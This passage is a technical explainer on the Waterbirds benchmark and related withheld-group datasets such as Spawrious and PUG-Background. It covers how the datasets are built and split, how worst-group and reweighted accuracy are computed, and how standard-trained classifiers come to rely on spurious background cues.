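# Waterbirds and withheld-group benchmarks: testing whether models rely on spurious correlations

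## How Waterbirds is built and scored

Waterbirds is a collection of bird pictures for testing image classifiers. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, albatrosses, ducks) from landbirds (sparrows, warblers, woodpeckers). Every picture has a background of either water or land, and in the training pictures the background nearly always matches the type of bird. A classifier can therefore score well either by recognising the bird or by guessing it from the background. Waterbirds helps to show which one a classifier is doing.

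Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), while working on a training method aimed at models that do well on average but fail on particular kinds of example. Researchers still use the dataset; *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses it to evaluate concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that represent human concepts. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

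Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four combinations. The grid shows them with the number of training images in each.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 1,057 | 56 |
| **Landbird** | 184 | 3,498 |

The rows of the grid are the *label*, the property the model has to predict. The columns are the *attribute*, another property of the input that may be correlated with the label. Each cell is a *group*, which contains all the examples that share one combination of label and attribute. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are *rare groups*, which have few training examples.

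The rare groups, such as gulls in forests and sparrows over lakes, provide most of the evidence about whether a model follows a rule based on the bird or one based on the background. The two rules give opposite answers for these images. For a gull over the sea, both rules give "waterbird", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model uses.

In the training images, the correlation coefficient between bird type and background is 0.87. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of the images with a land background, and waterbirds appear in 85.2% of those with a water background. This is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data, but the people who set the task do not want it to guide the prediction. Calling it spurious is a judgement about the task, since real gulls do live near water and a birdwatcher would be right to consider habitat when identifying a distant bird. In Waterbirds,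 the species alone determines the label, so a classifier that labels a mallard in front of a bamboo forest "landbird" is wrong.

Ordinary training does little to discourage the use of the background. *Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the quantity as

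J(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label and n is the number of training images. The loss is usually a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Sorting the images by group turns the same sum into a weighted average of four group losses, and each weight is the group's share of the training set:

J(θ) = 0.730 · L(landbird on land) + 0.220 · L(waterbird on water) + 0.038 · L(landbird on water) + 0.012 · L(waterbird on land)

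An improvement on landbirds on land thus counts about 62 times as much as an equal improvement on waterbirds on land.

### Cutting out birds and pasting them onto scenes

Sagawa and colleagues built every Waterbirds image from two existing collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 species. Each CUB photograph comes with the species name and a mask that marks the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. They used the mask to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from Places.

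The birds that count as waterbirds are eleven kinds of seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and six kinds of bird that the team classed as waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other species in CUB counts as a landbird.

The species labels probably contain a mistake. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, a 2021 paper that follows the same division of species, lists the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee as seabirds, though all three are land birds. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the Waterbirds idea to models that process both images and text, also counts them as waterbirds in its test set. All three names contain the letters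 "tern", so the likely cause is a text search for terns that also matched "Western" and "Eastern". CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so about 180 images would be affected, or roughly 7% of all the waterbirds. A network can still learn these three species as exceptions, since they carry the same label in training and test, but a person who sorted the test images correctly by biology would score below 100%.

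The water backgrounds are ocean and natural lake scenes from Places, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forest and broadleaf forest scenes from the same source. Because all the land is forest, a classifier can easily tell the dense foliage from open water, which affects how difficult the test is. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often dominate the image, which they give as one reason classifiers so often come to depend on them.

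In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds appear against forest. The exceptions are 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds, which appear against forest, and 184 of the 3,682 landbirds, which appear against water. The team chose the 95% figure, and its published code lets other researchers pick different scenes or group sizes.

Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, has a copy of Waterbirds that lists each image with its label, background and species. The first rows mostly show black-footed albatrosses over water, with an occasional one in front of trees. Further down, several rows show groove-billed anis, black birds in the cuckoo family, on land, followed by a single one over water.

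### Training, validation and test images

CUB has an official division into 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, and Sagawa and colleagues kept it. They then set aside a random fifth of the training photographs as a validation set, the images on which researchers compare settings and decide when to stop training. That leaves 4,795 images for training and 1,199 for validation. *Mind the GAP*, a 2024 paper on training methods for data of this kind, lists the size of every group in every split:

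| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The validation and test columns, unlike the training column, split each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. The background therefore carries no information about the bird in the test set, and the correlation falls from 0.87 to zero. The classes are still unequal in size because CUB has more landbirds, which appear in 78% of the test images.

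The even split gives the test set enough waterbirds on land, the group that matters most, to measure accuracy on them reliably. If the test set had followed the training mix, it would have had only about 64 of them. Because the images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, the team could create as many rare combinations as it had birds for. Sagawa and colleagues note that they could do this only for Waterbirds, because they had no way to produce more examples of the rare groups in their other datasets.

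The even validation set is a more debatable choice. A validation set is usually a random slice of the training data with the same skew, so 1,199 images would include about 14 waterbirds on land. The actual validation set has 133, more than twice as many as the training set. A researcher who picks settings by their results on these 133 images uses information about the rare group that a practitioner with skewed data would not have. Sagawa and colleagues were open about this choice. They wanted stable settings so that they could compare training methods fairly, and they warned that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

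### Worst-group accuracy and the reweighted average

The main score is *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For a group g with n(g) test images,

Acc(g) = (number of images in g that the model classifies correctly) / n(g)

and the score takes the smallest of the four values:

WGA = min over g of Acc(g)

Roder and Schweighofer use this form. Liu and colleagues state the same measure as the largest error rate over the groups, so a worst-group error of 40% is the same result as a worst-group accuracy of 60%. Group sizes do not affect the minimum, and higher accuracy on the other three groups cannot offset failures on waterbirds on land.

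Most papers print an average accuracy next to the worst-group figure, and on Waterbirds this average needs some care. It is usually not the share of the 5,794 test images that the model gets right. Sagawa and colleagues first compute the accuracy in each test group and then average the four values with the training proportions as weights:

Average = 0.730 · Acc(landbird on land) + 0.220 · Acc(waterbird on water) + 0.038 · Acc(landbird on water) + 0.012 · Acc(waterbird on land)

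These are the weights that standard training places on the group losses. The weighted average estimates the model's accuracy on new images with the same mix of groups as the training images, which is what people normally mean by test accuracy. A plain average over the even test set would instead estimate its accuracy when bird and background are unrelated.

The even split of the test set reduces the uncertainty that comes from small groups, because it supplies 642 waterbirds on land where the training mix would have supplied about 64. The reweighting then restores the training mix in the average. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, a 2022 paper that follows the same procedure, conflates these two steps when it explains the reweighting as a way to reduce the uncertainty.

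Roder and Schweighofer report plain accuracy over the test images instead of weighting each group by its share of the training set, because in some of their experiments the training set lacks certain groups altogether. Those groups would get a weight of zero, so the model's accuracy on them would not affect the average. Their averages are therefore not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, even for the same model.

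The same caution applies to scores that subtract one figure from the other. Wang and colleagues report a "performance gap", which is the accuracy on the whole test set minus the accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, such a gap would depend heavily on which average a researcher used, as the second calculation below shows.

### Two classifiers, scored by hand

Take first an imaginary classifier that uses the background and nothing else. It outputs "waterbird" for every water scene and "landbird" for every forest. On the training images it is right for the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water, and wrong for everything else:

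(3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%

On the test images the same rule is right for 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds:

(2,255 + 642) / 5,794 = 50.0%

This classifier's accuracy is 100% in the two matching groups and 0% for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Its reweighted average is again 95.0%. Reporting only that average would make the classifier look good, even though erasing every bird from the pictures would not change its output.

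A classifier that outputs "landbird" for every image also has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though the background has no influence on it. It scores 76.8% on the reweighted average and 77.8% on the raw test images, far above the background rule's 50%. It fails on both groups of waterbirds, whereas the background rule fails on one group of waterbirds and one of landbirds. The two classifiers can therefore be told apart by their four group accuracies, but not by worst-group accuracy alone.

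The other worked example uses a real network. In the slides for their paper, Sagawa and colleagues give the error of a model with standard training for each group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. Each group contributes its error times its weight to the average error.

| Group | Error | Weight in training mix | Points of error | Weight in raw test set | Points of error |
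|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.4% | 73.0% | 0.29 | 38.9% | 0.16 |
| Waterbird on water | 5% | 22.0% | 1.10 | 11.1% | 0.55 |
| Landbird on water | 21% | 3.8% | 0.81 | 38.9% | 8.17 |
| Waterbird on land | 40% | 1.2% | 0.47 | 11.1% | 4.43 |
| Sum | | | 2.7 | | 13.3 |

With the training weights, the errors add up to 2.7%, which gives the average accuracy of 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues report. With the raw test images, they add up to 13.3%, for an accuracy of about 87%. Both figures are correct for the same network. The performance gap would be 37 points using the first average and 27 using the second.

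Waterbirds on land, the worst group, have an error rate eight times that of waterbirds on water, but they add less than half as much to the total error in the reweighted average. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land and made no other mistakes would have a reweighted average accuracy of 98.8%, higher than the real network's 97.3%.

Raw accuracy on the test set is more sensitive to such failures, but the group figures are still needed. A model with an error of 13.3% in every group would have the same raw accuracy as the network on the slides, about 87%. Its worst-group accuracy would also be about 87%, compared with 60% for the network.

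### How precise a worst-group figure is

A test group is a sample, and an accuracy measured on it has a sampling error. If the true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The smallest test groups in Waterbirds have 642 images each. The 60% accuracy in the worked example therefore has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 642) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 56% to 64%. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 2.0 points, and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. At 91.4% it is 1.1 points.

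Sagawa and colleagues report such errors in a table, and the formula reproduces them: 1.9 points for a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, 1.3 for 88.0% and 1.1 for 91.4%. So if two methods are each tested once on Waterbirds, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one is better, while a difference of thirty points is much stronger evidence.

The even split makes the accuracy estimate for waterbirds on land less noisy. If the test set had only 64 of these images, the standard error at 60% accuracy would be about 6 points, and the 95% interval would run from 48% to 72%. The validation set has 133, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points, still large for a number that researchers use to choose between models. A skewed validation set would have 14, and the standard error would be 13 points, making the choice nearly random.

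The formula omits two sources of error. The first is chance in training, such as the order of the images, which makes two runs of the same method produce different networks. Roder and Schweighofer trained each of their models five times and give a spread of 3.3 points for the worst-group accuracy of standard training, more than the sampling error of a single measurement. The second is a bias from scoring a model by its lowest measured accuracy. If the true accuracy is exactly 90% in all four groups, chance will push some measured values above 90% and others below, so the lowest will be about one point too low on average. The bias disappears when one group is clearly worse than the rest, as in the worked example, where 60% and 79% are many standard errors apart. It matters mainly for models that have nearly closed the gap between groups.

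### The same design with faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues applied the same scheme to two existing datasets that already contained the correlation. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is hair colour (blond or not), the attribute is gender as the dataset records it, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man. About 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the contradictions by adding a negation, so the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the training data, 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. Three labels and two values of the attribute give six groups, and the smallest, entailment with a negation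 word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. The score for both datasets is again the accuracy on the worst group, but they differ from Waterbirds in other ways. Liu and colleagues count women who are not blond as a minority group in CelebA because they go against the correlation, although they are the largest group, with 71,629 training images. Gender in CelebA is also a poor counterpart to the background in Waterbirds, since a classifier that outputs "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right on only 55% of the training images. The team also could not create new test cases for either dataset. It reshuffled the public part of MultiNLI, putting 50% of the pairs into training, 20% into validation and 30% into the test set, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. For CelebA it kept the official split, which leaves 180 blond men in the test set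 and a standard error of 3.7 points at an accuracy of 47.8%, about twice the error on Waterbirds.

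## Rare combinations and withheld combinations

In standard Waterbirds, two groups are small but neither is empty, so a classifier that follows the background alone gets some training images wrong. Some other benchmarks take such groups out of training altogether. A *withheld group* is a group with no training examples, which researchers use only for testing. (A held-out test set is something else, since it normally contains new images from the same groups as the training set.)

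Researchers have used Waterbirds with all four groups in the training data, with one group missing, and with both mismatched groups missing. The last version is called 100% Waterbirds because all the training birds, rather than 95% of them, have the matching background. The three designs test different things, although they appear to differ only in degree.

### Which rules fit the training images

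Suppose a classifier's inputs are whether the bird is a waterbird and whether the background is water. A rule assigns one of two labels to each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. If the training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, four of the 16 rules label both combinations correctly.

| Image | Bird rule | Background rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
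|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | waterbird | landbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on water | landbird | waterbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | landbird | landbird | landbird | landbird |

The "both" rule outputs "waterbird" only for a waterbird in front of water. The "either" rule outputs "waterbird" if the bird is a waterbird or the background is water. The missing groups determine which of the four rules fit the training images perfectly.

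| Missing from training | Rules that fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard Waterbirds) | bird |
| Waterbirds on land | bird, "both" |
| Landbirds on water | bird, "either" |
| Both mismatched groups | bird, background, "both", "either" |

Each missing group doubles the number of rules that fit.

In standard Waterbirds, only the bird rule fits all the training images, so a classifier that fails on waterbirds on land has failed to learn from examples in its training set, though there are only 56 of them. We can't tell from this test what the classifier would have done without those images.

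When both mismatched groups are missing from the training data, the background rule and the bird rule work equally well on every training image, so the data can't correct a classifier that follows the background. Its answers on the missing groups therefore reveal a bias that comes from the network, its earlier training, and the procedure that adjusts its weights.

If only waterbirds on land are missing, the training set still contains 184 landbirds on water, and the background rule gets all of them wrong. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly must therefore use more than the background, unless it has memorised these exceptions. It may be following the "both" rule, which predicts "waterbird" only when the bird is a waterbird and the background is water. Failing on waterbirds on land would then show that the classifier needs a water background to predict "waterbird", not that it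 makes no use of the bird.

### One missing group and the sign of a linear score

The same gap appears in the simplest kind of classifier, one that adds up weighted evidence. Let x be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let z be 1 for water and 0 for land. The classifier computes

s(x, z) = c + b·x + a·z

and outputs "waterbird" if s is above zero. If waterbirds on land are missing, a perfect fit to the other three groups requires

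- landbird on land: c < 0
- landbird on water: c + a < 0
- waterbird on water: c + a + b > 0

The score for a waterbird on land is c + b, which can also be written in terms of the other three scores:

s(waterbird on land) = s(waterbird on water) + s(landbird on land) − s(landbird on water)

On the right, the first term is positive and the second is negative. The third subtracts a negative number, so it increases the total. The total can be positive or negative, as three choices of weights show.

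| Weights (c, b, a) | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | **+1** |
| −3, 2, 2 | −3 | −1 | +1 | **−1** |
| −2, 3, 1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | **+1** |

All three classifiers have perfect training accuracy. The weights in the top row give the bird rule, and those in the middle row give the "both" rule. The classifier in the bottom row is right on all four groups, yet the background still moves its score by a full point. A correct answer on a withheld group therefore shows only that the background did not outweigh the bird, and the background may still have influenced the score.

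A learner biased toward small weights would select the top row here. For every training score to be at least 1 away from zero, the weight on the bird has to be at least 2, but the weight on the background can be zero. A single missing group might therefore do little harm if x and z are clean, but a network has to work them out from pixels.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a noisy example that translates easily into birds. Each image is two numbers. The first varies around +1 for landbirds and −1 for waterbirds, the second varies around +1 for water and −1 for land, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Three groups are equally common in training and waterbirds on land are absent. The best possible classifier for this training mix outputs "landbird" whenever

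2x₁ + log(1 + e^(−2x₂)) > 0

where x₁ is the evidence about the bird and x₂ the evidence about the background. The second term grows as the background looks more like land, because every land image in training shows a landbird. Working the example through gives this classifier an accuracy of about 87% on the training groups, against 84% for one that uses x₁ alone. On waterbirds on land it gets about 46%, and the classifier that uses x₁ alone still gets 84%. With noisy evidence, then, using the background is the correct solution to the training problem, and it costs 38 points on the withheld group.

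Real networks lose accuracy in much the same way. Mahajan and colleagues removed each of the four Waterbirds groups in turn from the training and validation sets and left the test set unchanged. Averaged over the four removals, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 43.0%, compared with 62.3% when no group was missing. This average includes removals of the matching groups, so it is not a figure for waterbirds on land. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, fell from 87.3% to 42.3%. It gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss, so it cannot compensate for a group that has no training examples.

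Their own method, compositional risk minimization (CRM), reached 78.7%. It assumes that bird and background each contribute a separate term to the log-probability of an image. Under that assumption, the identity above holds for the terms themselves, not just for a score whose sign is known, so the three groups in training determine the fourth. CRM trains a classifier to predict bird and background together. It then replaces the groups' training frequencies, including the missing group's zero, with equal frequencies and recomputes an offset for each group. Without the recomputed offsets, it reached only 55.7%. The gain over standard training thus comes from an assumption about how images arise and a guess about how common each group will be in the test, neither of which the three groups provide.

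Groups can also be missing without anyone removing them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) uses pictures of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. There were no malignant lesions with patches, so the researchers created them by adding patches to 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. A classifier that outputs "malignant" only when the lesion looks malignant and there is no patch would fit all the original images but miss any cancer with a patch in the frame.

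Withholding a group's labels is less strict than withholding its images. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains on three Waterbirds groups and tests on waterbirds on land, but it belongs to a line of work in which the model also gets unlabelled images of the kind it will be tested on. In its version with coloured digits, the training data include 2,998 unlabelled images from the fourth group. A good result in this setting does not show that a model can handle a combination it has never seen.

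Researchers have also tested image generators by withholding a combination of attributes. *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations* (Georgopoulos, Chrysos and colleagues, 2020) removed smiling women from a set of face photographs and orange 2s from a set of coloured digits, then had image generators produce them. Separate classifiers checked the standard generators' pictures for the requested attributes, and accuracy was mostly below chance.

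### Waterbirds at 100%

When both mismatched groups are missing, the training data constrain the linear score even less. A perfect fit requires only c < 0 and c + a + b > 0, so only the sum of the bird and background weights matters, and either feature could carry all of it. A learner biased towards small weights splits the sum evenly. With the same margin as before, this gives c = −1, a = 1 and b = 1, and both mismatched groups score exactly zero. If the network's features represent the background even slightly more strongly than the bird, the model classifies both groups by background.

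CRM's additive assumption doesn't help either when the training data contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. CRM can fill in one missing group by adding and subtracting the other three, but no combination of these two groups gives a waterbird on land. Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM can't be extended past this limit without further assumptions.

*Attention IoU* (2025) measured how scores change as the training data approaches this extreme, using versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the training birds had the matching background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 81% (± 2 points) at 50% to 21% (± 10 points) at 100%. At 50% the background carries no information about the bird, so the 81% reflects how hard the birds are to recognise in this set-up. The correlation therefore accounts for 60 of the 79 points between 21% and a perfect score. Heat maps of the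 image regions that influenced the output also shifted from the bird towards the background as the correlation grew.

A model that used only the background would score 0% in the worst group, so the bird had some influence even at 100%. The wide 10-point margin is also consistent with training data that don't determine the answer, but there are too few figures to distinguish this from ordinary variation between runs.

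Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) found something similar in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They trained on the two matching groups only, and a pair of independently trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Ordinary training pushes each network towards the same easy features, so training several may not produce one that relies on the bird.

Their own method, DivDis, reached 82.4%. It trains one network with two outputs that must both fit the labelled images but give nearly statistically independent answers on a separate set of unlabelled images. The unlabelled images are the standard Waterbirds validation set, which contains all four groups, so an output that follows the bird and one that follows the background can disagree there. The method then obtains the labels of 16 images on which the outputs differ most, and keeps the output that gets more of them right. Four such labels were enough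 for it to beat two other methods that used 128. The 82.4% is good evidence that a network can learn the bird rule from images like these, but not that the two matching groups were enough, since the unlabelled images and the 16 labels supplied the information those groups lacked.

### Why the tester has to supply the intended rule

In the 100% Waterbirds training set, every waterbird appears against water and every landbird against land, so the same labels could train a network to recognise either birds or backgrounds. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) tests both possibilities. In the conventional task the network should classify the bird, and in the reversed task it should classify the background. The researchers rewarded the network for using the region inside a box around the bird in the first task and the region outside the box in the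 second. Accuracy improved in both.

For a network trained without such guidance, the two tasks differ only in how the tester marks the answers. On a mismatched image the bird rule and the background rule always disagree, so one of them counts the output as correct and the other as wrong. For each mismatched group g,

Acc(g, bird task) + Acc(g, background task) = 100%

A network that outputs "waterbird" for 21% of the waterbirds on land scores 21% on this group if the task is to classify birds. The same outputs score 79% if the task is to classify backgrounds, so the low score is a fault only once someone has specified birds as the task.

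Lee and colleagues point out that two rules with almost no error on the training distribution must give almost the same answers on any new sample from it, so neither more data of the same kind nor an ordinary validation set can separate them. In their example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show whether the label depends on the animal or the background. Someone has to provide that picture, or inspect which features the network uses and judge whether they are the right ones. In another of their experiments, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or a truck, and heat maps show that one output uses the digit and the other uses the photo. A person can choose between the outputs from one image, but only if they already know that the photo is what matters.

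Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, cite a similar theoretical result, that no method can remove shortcuts without some prior assumption about the data. They assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task, and train one network to avoid whatever a second, ordinary network learns. This assumption is reasonable on Waterbirds. In the reversed task, however, the easy feature is the intended one, so their method would steer the network away from it.

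A written description of the task can also supply the missing information. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) uses one to direct a network's attention to the bird. The point of highest attention fell on the bird 69.4% of the time on standard Waterbirds and 59.3% on the 100% version, so the guidance worked less well when the training images contained no counterexamples to the background rule.

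### Spawrious and correlations between groups of classes

With two classes and two backgrounds, the background can fully predict the label. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which it can't fully do so. Its 152,064 images show four breeds of dog in six kinds of place. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion generated them, and a captioning model helped discard pictures without a visible dog.

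Its *many-to-many* design ties a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. In the version labelled "Hard", the training set has these combinations:

| | Beach | Snow | Mountain | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bulldog** | training | training | test | test |
| **Dachshund** | training | training | test | test |
| **Labrador** | test | test | training | training |
| **Corgi** | test | test | training | training |

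Eight of the 16 combinations appear only in the test. The correlation between the pair of breeds and the pair of backgrounds is 1 in training and −1 in the test.

In the training set, a dog on a beach is always a bulldog or a dachshund, so a classifier can fit the training data perfectly in two ways. It can recognise all four breeds by the dog alone, or it can use the background to narrow the answer to a pair of breeds and the dog to choose between them. On the test images, the second strategy always picks the wrong pair, so its accuracy is 0%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

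All the training methods that Lynch and colleagues tried reached 98% to 99% on new images with the training combinations. On the withheld combinations of the Hard version, standard training reached 47.0% with a small network (ResNet18) and 58.7% with a larger one (ResNet50), both pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. These results were well above chance, so the networks must have recognised many dogs despite the background, but their accuracy still fell by 40 points or more when the backgrounds were swapped. The best result on this version was 68.9%, from a method that aims to learn features that stay stable across environments.

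The collection also has a *one-to-one* design, in which each breed has its own typical background in 97% of the images in one part of the training set and 87% in the other. The remaining images show all four breeds against one shared background, so the learner gets some examples in which only the dog indicates the label. Test images put each breed on a background typical of another breed, a combination that is again withheld from training. With standard training, the larger network scored 71.3% to 77.5%, better than on the many-to-many versions except the easiest, where it scored 83.8%.

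Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations for each difficulty level partly by how badly standard training did on them, so its low score on "Hard" is to some extent a result of the selection. The order of difficulty also doesn't hold for every network. The larger network scored 53.1% on the many-to-many version labelled "Medium", below its 58.7% on "Hard".

### PUG-Background and a fall to almost nothing

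*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports the largest drop. The study used photorealistic computer-generated scenes with animals from 32 categories and 10 backgrounds. For the PUG-Background dataset, the researchers withheld combinations of an animal and a background from training. For example, penguins and deserts both appear in training, but not together. The training set has 11,520 images and the set with unseen combinations has 32,000.

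Unlike in Waterbirds, the network has to name everything in the scene, including the background. An answer counts as correct only if all three labels are right, two for the animals and one for the background.

Brady and colleagues first trained encoder-only networks, which map an image directly to labels, from scratch. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network trained with labels | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
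|---|---|---|
| With slot attention | 99.8% | 0.002% |
| With a transformer | 100.0% | 0.008% |

These figures are percentages, not fractions, so 0.002% of 32,000 images is less than one image, and 0.008% is between two and three. Random guessing would do better. With 10 backgrounds and 496 pairs of different animals, it would be right for about one image in 5,000, or 0.02%. A score below chance suggests that the networks were systematically wrong, as they would be if they only output combinations from the training set.

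The networks may have recognised more than the figure suggests, because the scoring is strict. A network that named both animals correctly every time but always got the background wrong would also score 0%. The result therefore shows that the networks almost never got a whole unseen scene right, but not how many of the animals they recognised.

The size of the drop also depends on which kind of combination is withheld. When Brady and colleagues withheld combinations of an animal and a texture, such as a blue elephant, the same two types of network scored 53.2% and 64.8%. With unseen pairs of animals, they scored 98.0% and 95.9%. The study's explanation is that the animals in these images never overlap, so a network can process each one separately, while an animal always covers part of its background. Training set size may also account for some of the difference, since the texture set has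 27,520 images, more than twice as many as PUG-Background.

A further experiment helps show whether the training images or the learner caused the failure. Brady and colleagues trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into separate slots for the animals and the background, and a decoder redraws the image from those slots. The encoder's accuracy on unseen combinations was 7.9%. They then shuffled slots between images so that the decoder drew new combinations, and trained the encoder on those drawings. Accuracy rose to 83.4% without any additional images from the dataset, and to 78.5% with a less constrained decoder. The 11,520 training images were therefore enough for a learner that builds scenes out of parts. The encoder-only networks failed because nothing in their training favoured that solution over the alternatives.

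Encoders pretrained on other images also did better than those trained from scratch, and larger-scale pretraining helped more. This improvement is harder to interpret, because a network pretrained on a huge collection of web photos may well have already seen the combinations withheld from the benchmark's training set.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) raises a related problem for text. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on new sequences. Some new sequences were equivalent to a training sequence, for example because swapping two operations didn't change the result. Models trained only on final outputs did well when the test contained many of these equivalents, but scored near zero when it contained none. A combination that is absent from the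 training list may therefore still not be new to the model.

### Withholding a background altogether

In all these designs, every type of animal and every background in the test also appears in training, and only the combination is new. A different test withholds a whole value of the attribute. In Waterbirds, this would mean training on both types of bird in water scenes only, then testing on forests.

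The background would then be the same in every training image, so it could not help predict the label, and the model would have no spurious correlation to learn. In the linear score, z would always be 1, and training would fix only the sum c + a. The score for a forest image would depend on how that sum happened to divide between c and a. A network that failed on forests might do so without using a shortcut, simply because it had never processed leaves and trunks. Mahajan and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of the problem, which allows new combinations of attribute values but no new values.

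Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours, is a practical example of a withheld value. Its test images come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the labelled training set, so differences between hospitals may affect images of both healthy and cancerous tissue. Lee and colleagues report 90.4% accuracy on these images for DivDis, with unlabelled images available during training, and between 67.7% and 86.7% for five other methods. These figures measure how well a classifier works at a new hospital. Testing whether it uses the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis would require training data in which tumours came mostly from one hospital, and test images in which that pattern was reversed.

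## What standard training does on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, also trained an ordinary image classifier on it, and later papers use the result as a baseline. The classifier was a ResNet50, a 50-layer network that many researchers use by default, pretrained on other photographs. They trained it on 4,795 Waterbirds images for 300 passes, in batches of 128, without cropping, flipping or otherwise altering the pictures.

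By the end of training, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its reweighted average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, was 60.0%. These are the results used in the earlier worked example.

The pattern was the same on the other two datasets. On CelebA, a ResNet50 had an average test accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On MultiNLI, the language model BERT had an average test accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%. Both models had a training accuracy of at least 99.9% in every group.

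### Fitting 56 exceptions without learning a rule from them

The perfect training score shows that the network learned the exceptions, even though they count for so little in the average loss. But much of what it learned from them applied only to those 56 pictures.

A ResNet50 has more than 20 million adjustable weights, so it can memorize the few dozen training images that show waterbirds on land. It can learn to label each one "waterbird" from an incidental detail, such as an odd branch, a patch of light or the outline of one particular gull, and still use the background to classify everything else. A new image of a gull in a forest has none of those details, so the network classifies it by its background.

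This is only partly memorisation, since a network relying on the background alone would score 0% on new waterbirds on land instead of 60%. Accuracy falls by about 35 points for waterbirds when the scene changes from water to forest, and by about 21 points for landbirds when it changes from forest to water. The network has evidently learned a good deal about birds, but the background still outweighs it in a large minority of cases.

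### Why a penalty or an early stop makes things worse

The standard way to reduce memorisation is to make it harder for the network to fit every training image. Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first was to strengthen the penalty on large weights, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They raised λ from 0.0001, the usual value for a ResNet50, to 1.0. The second was to stop training after a single pass through the images.

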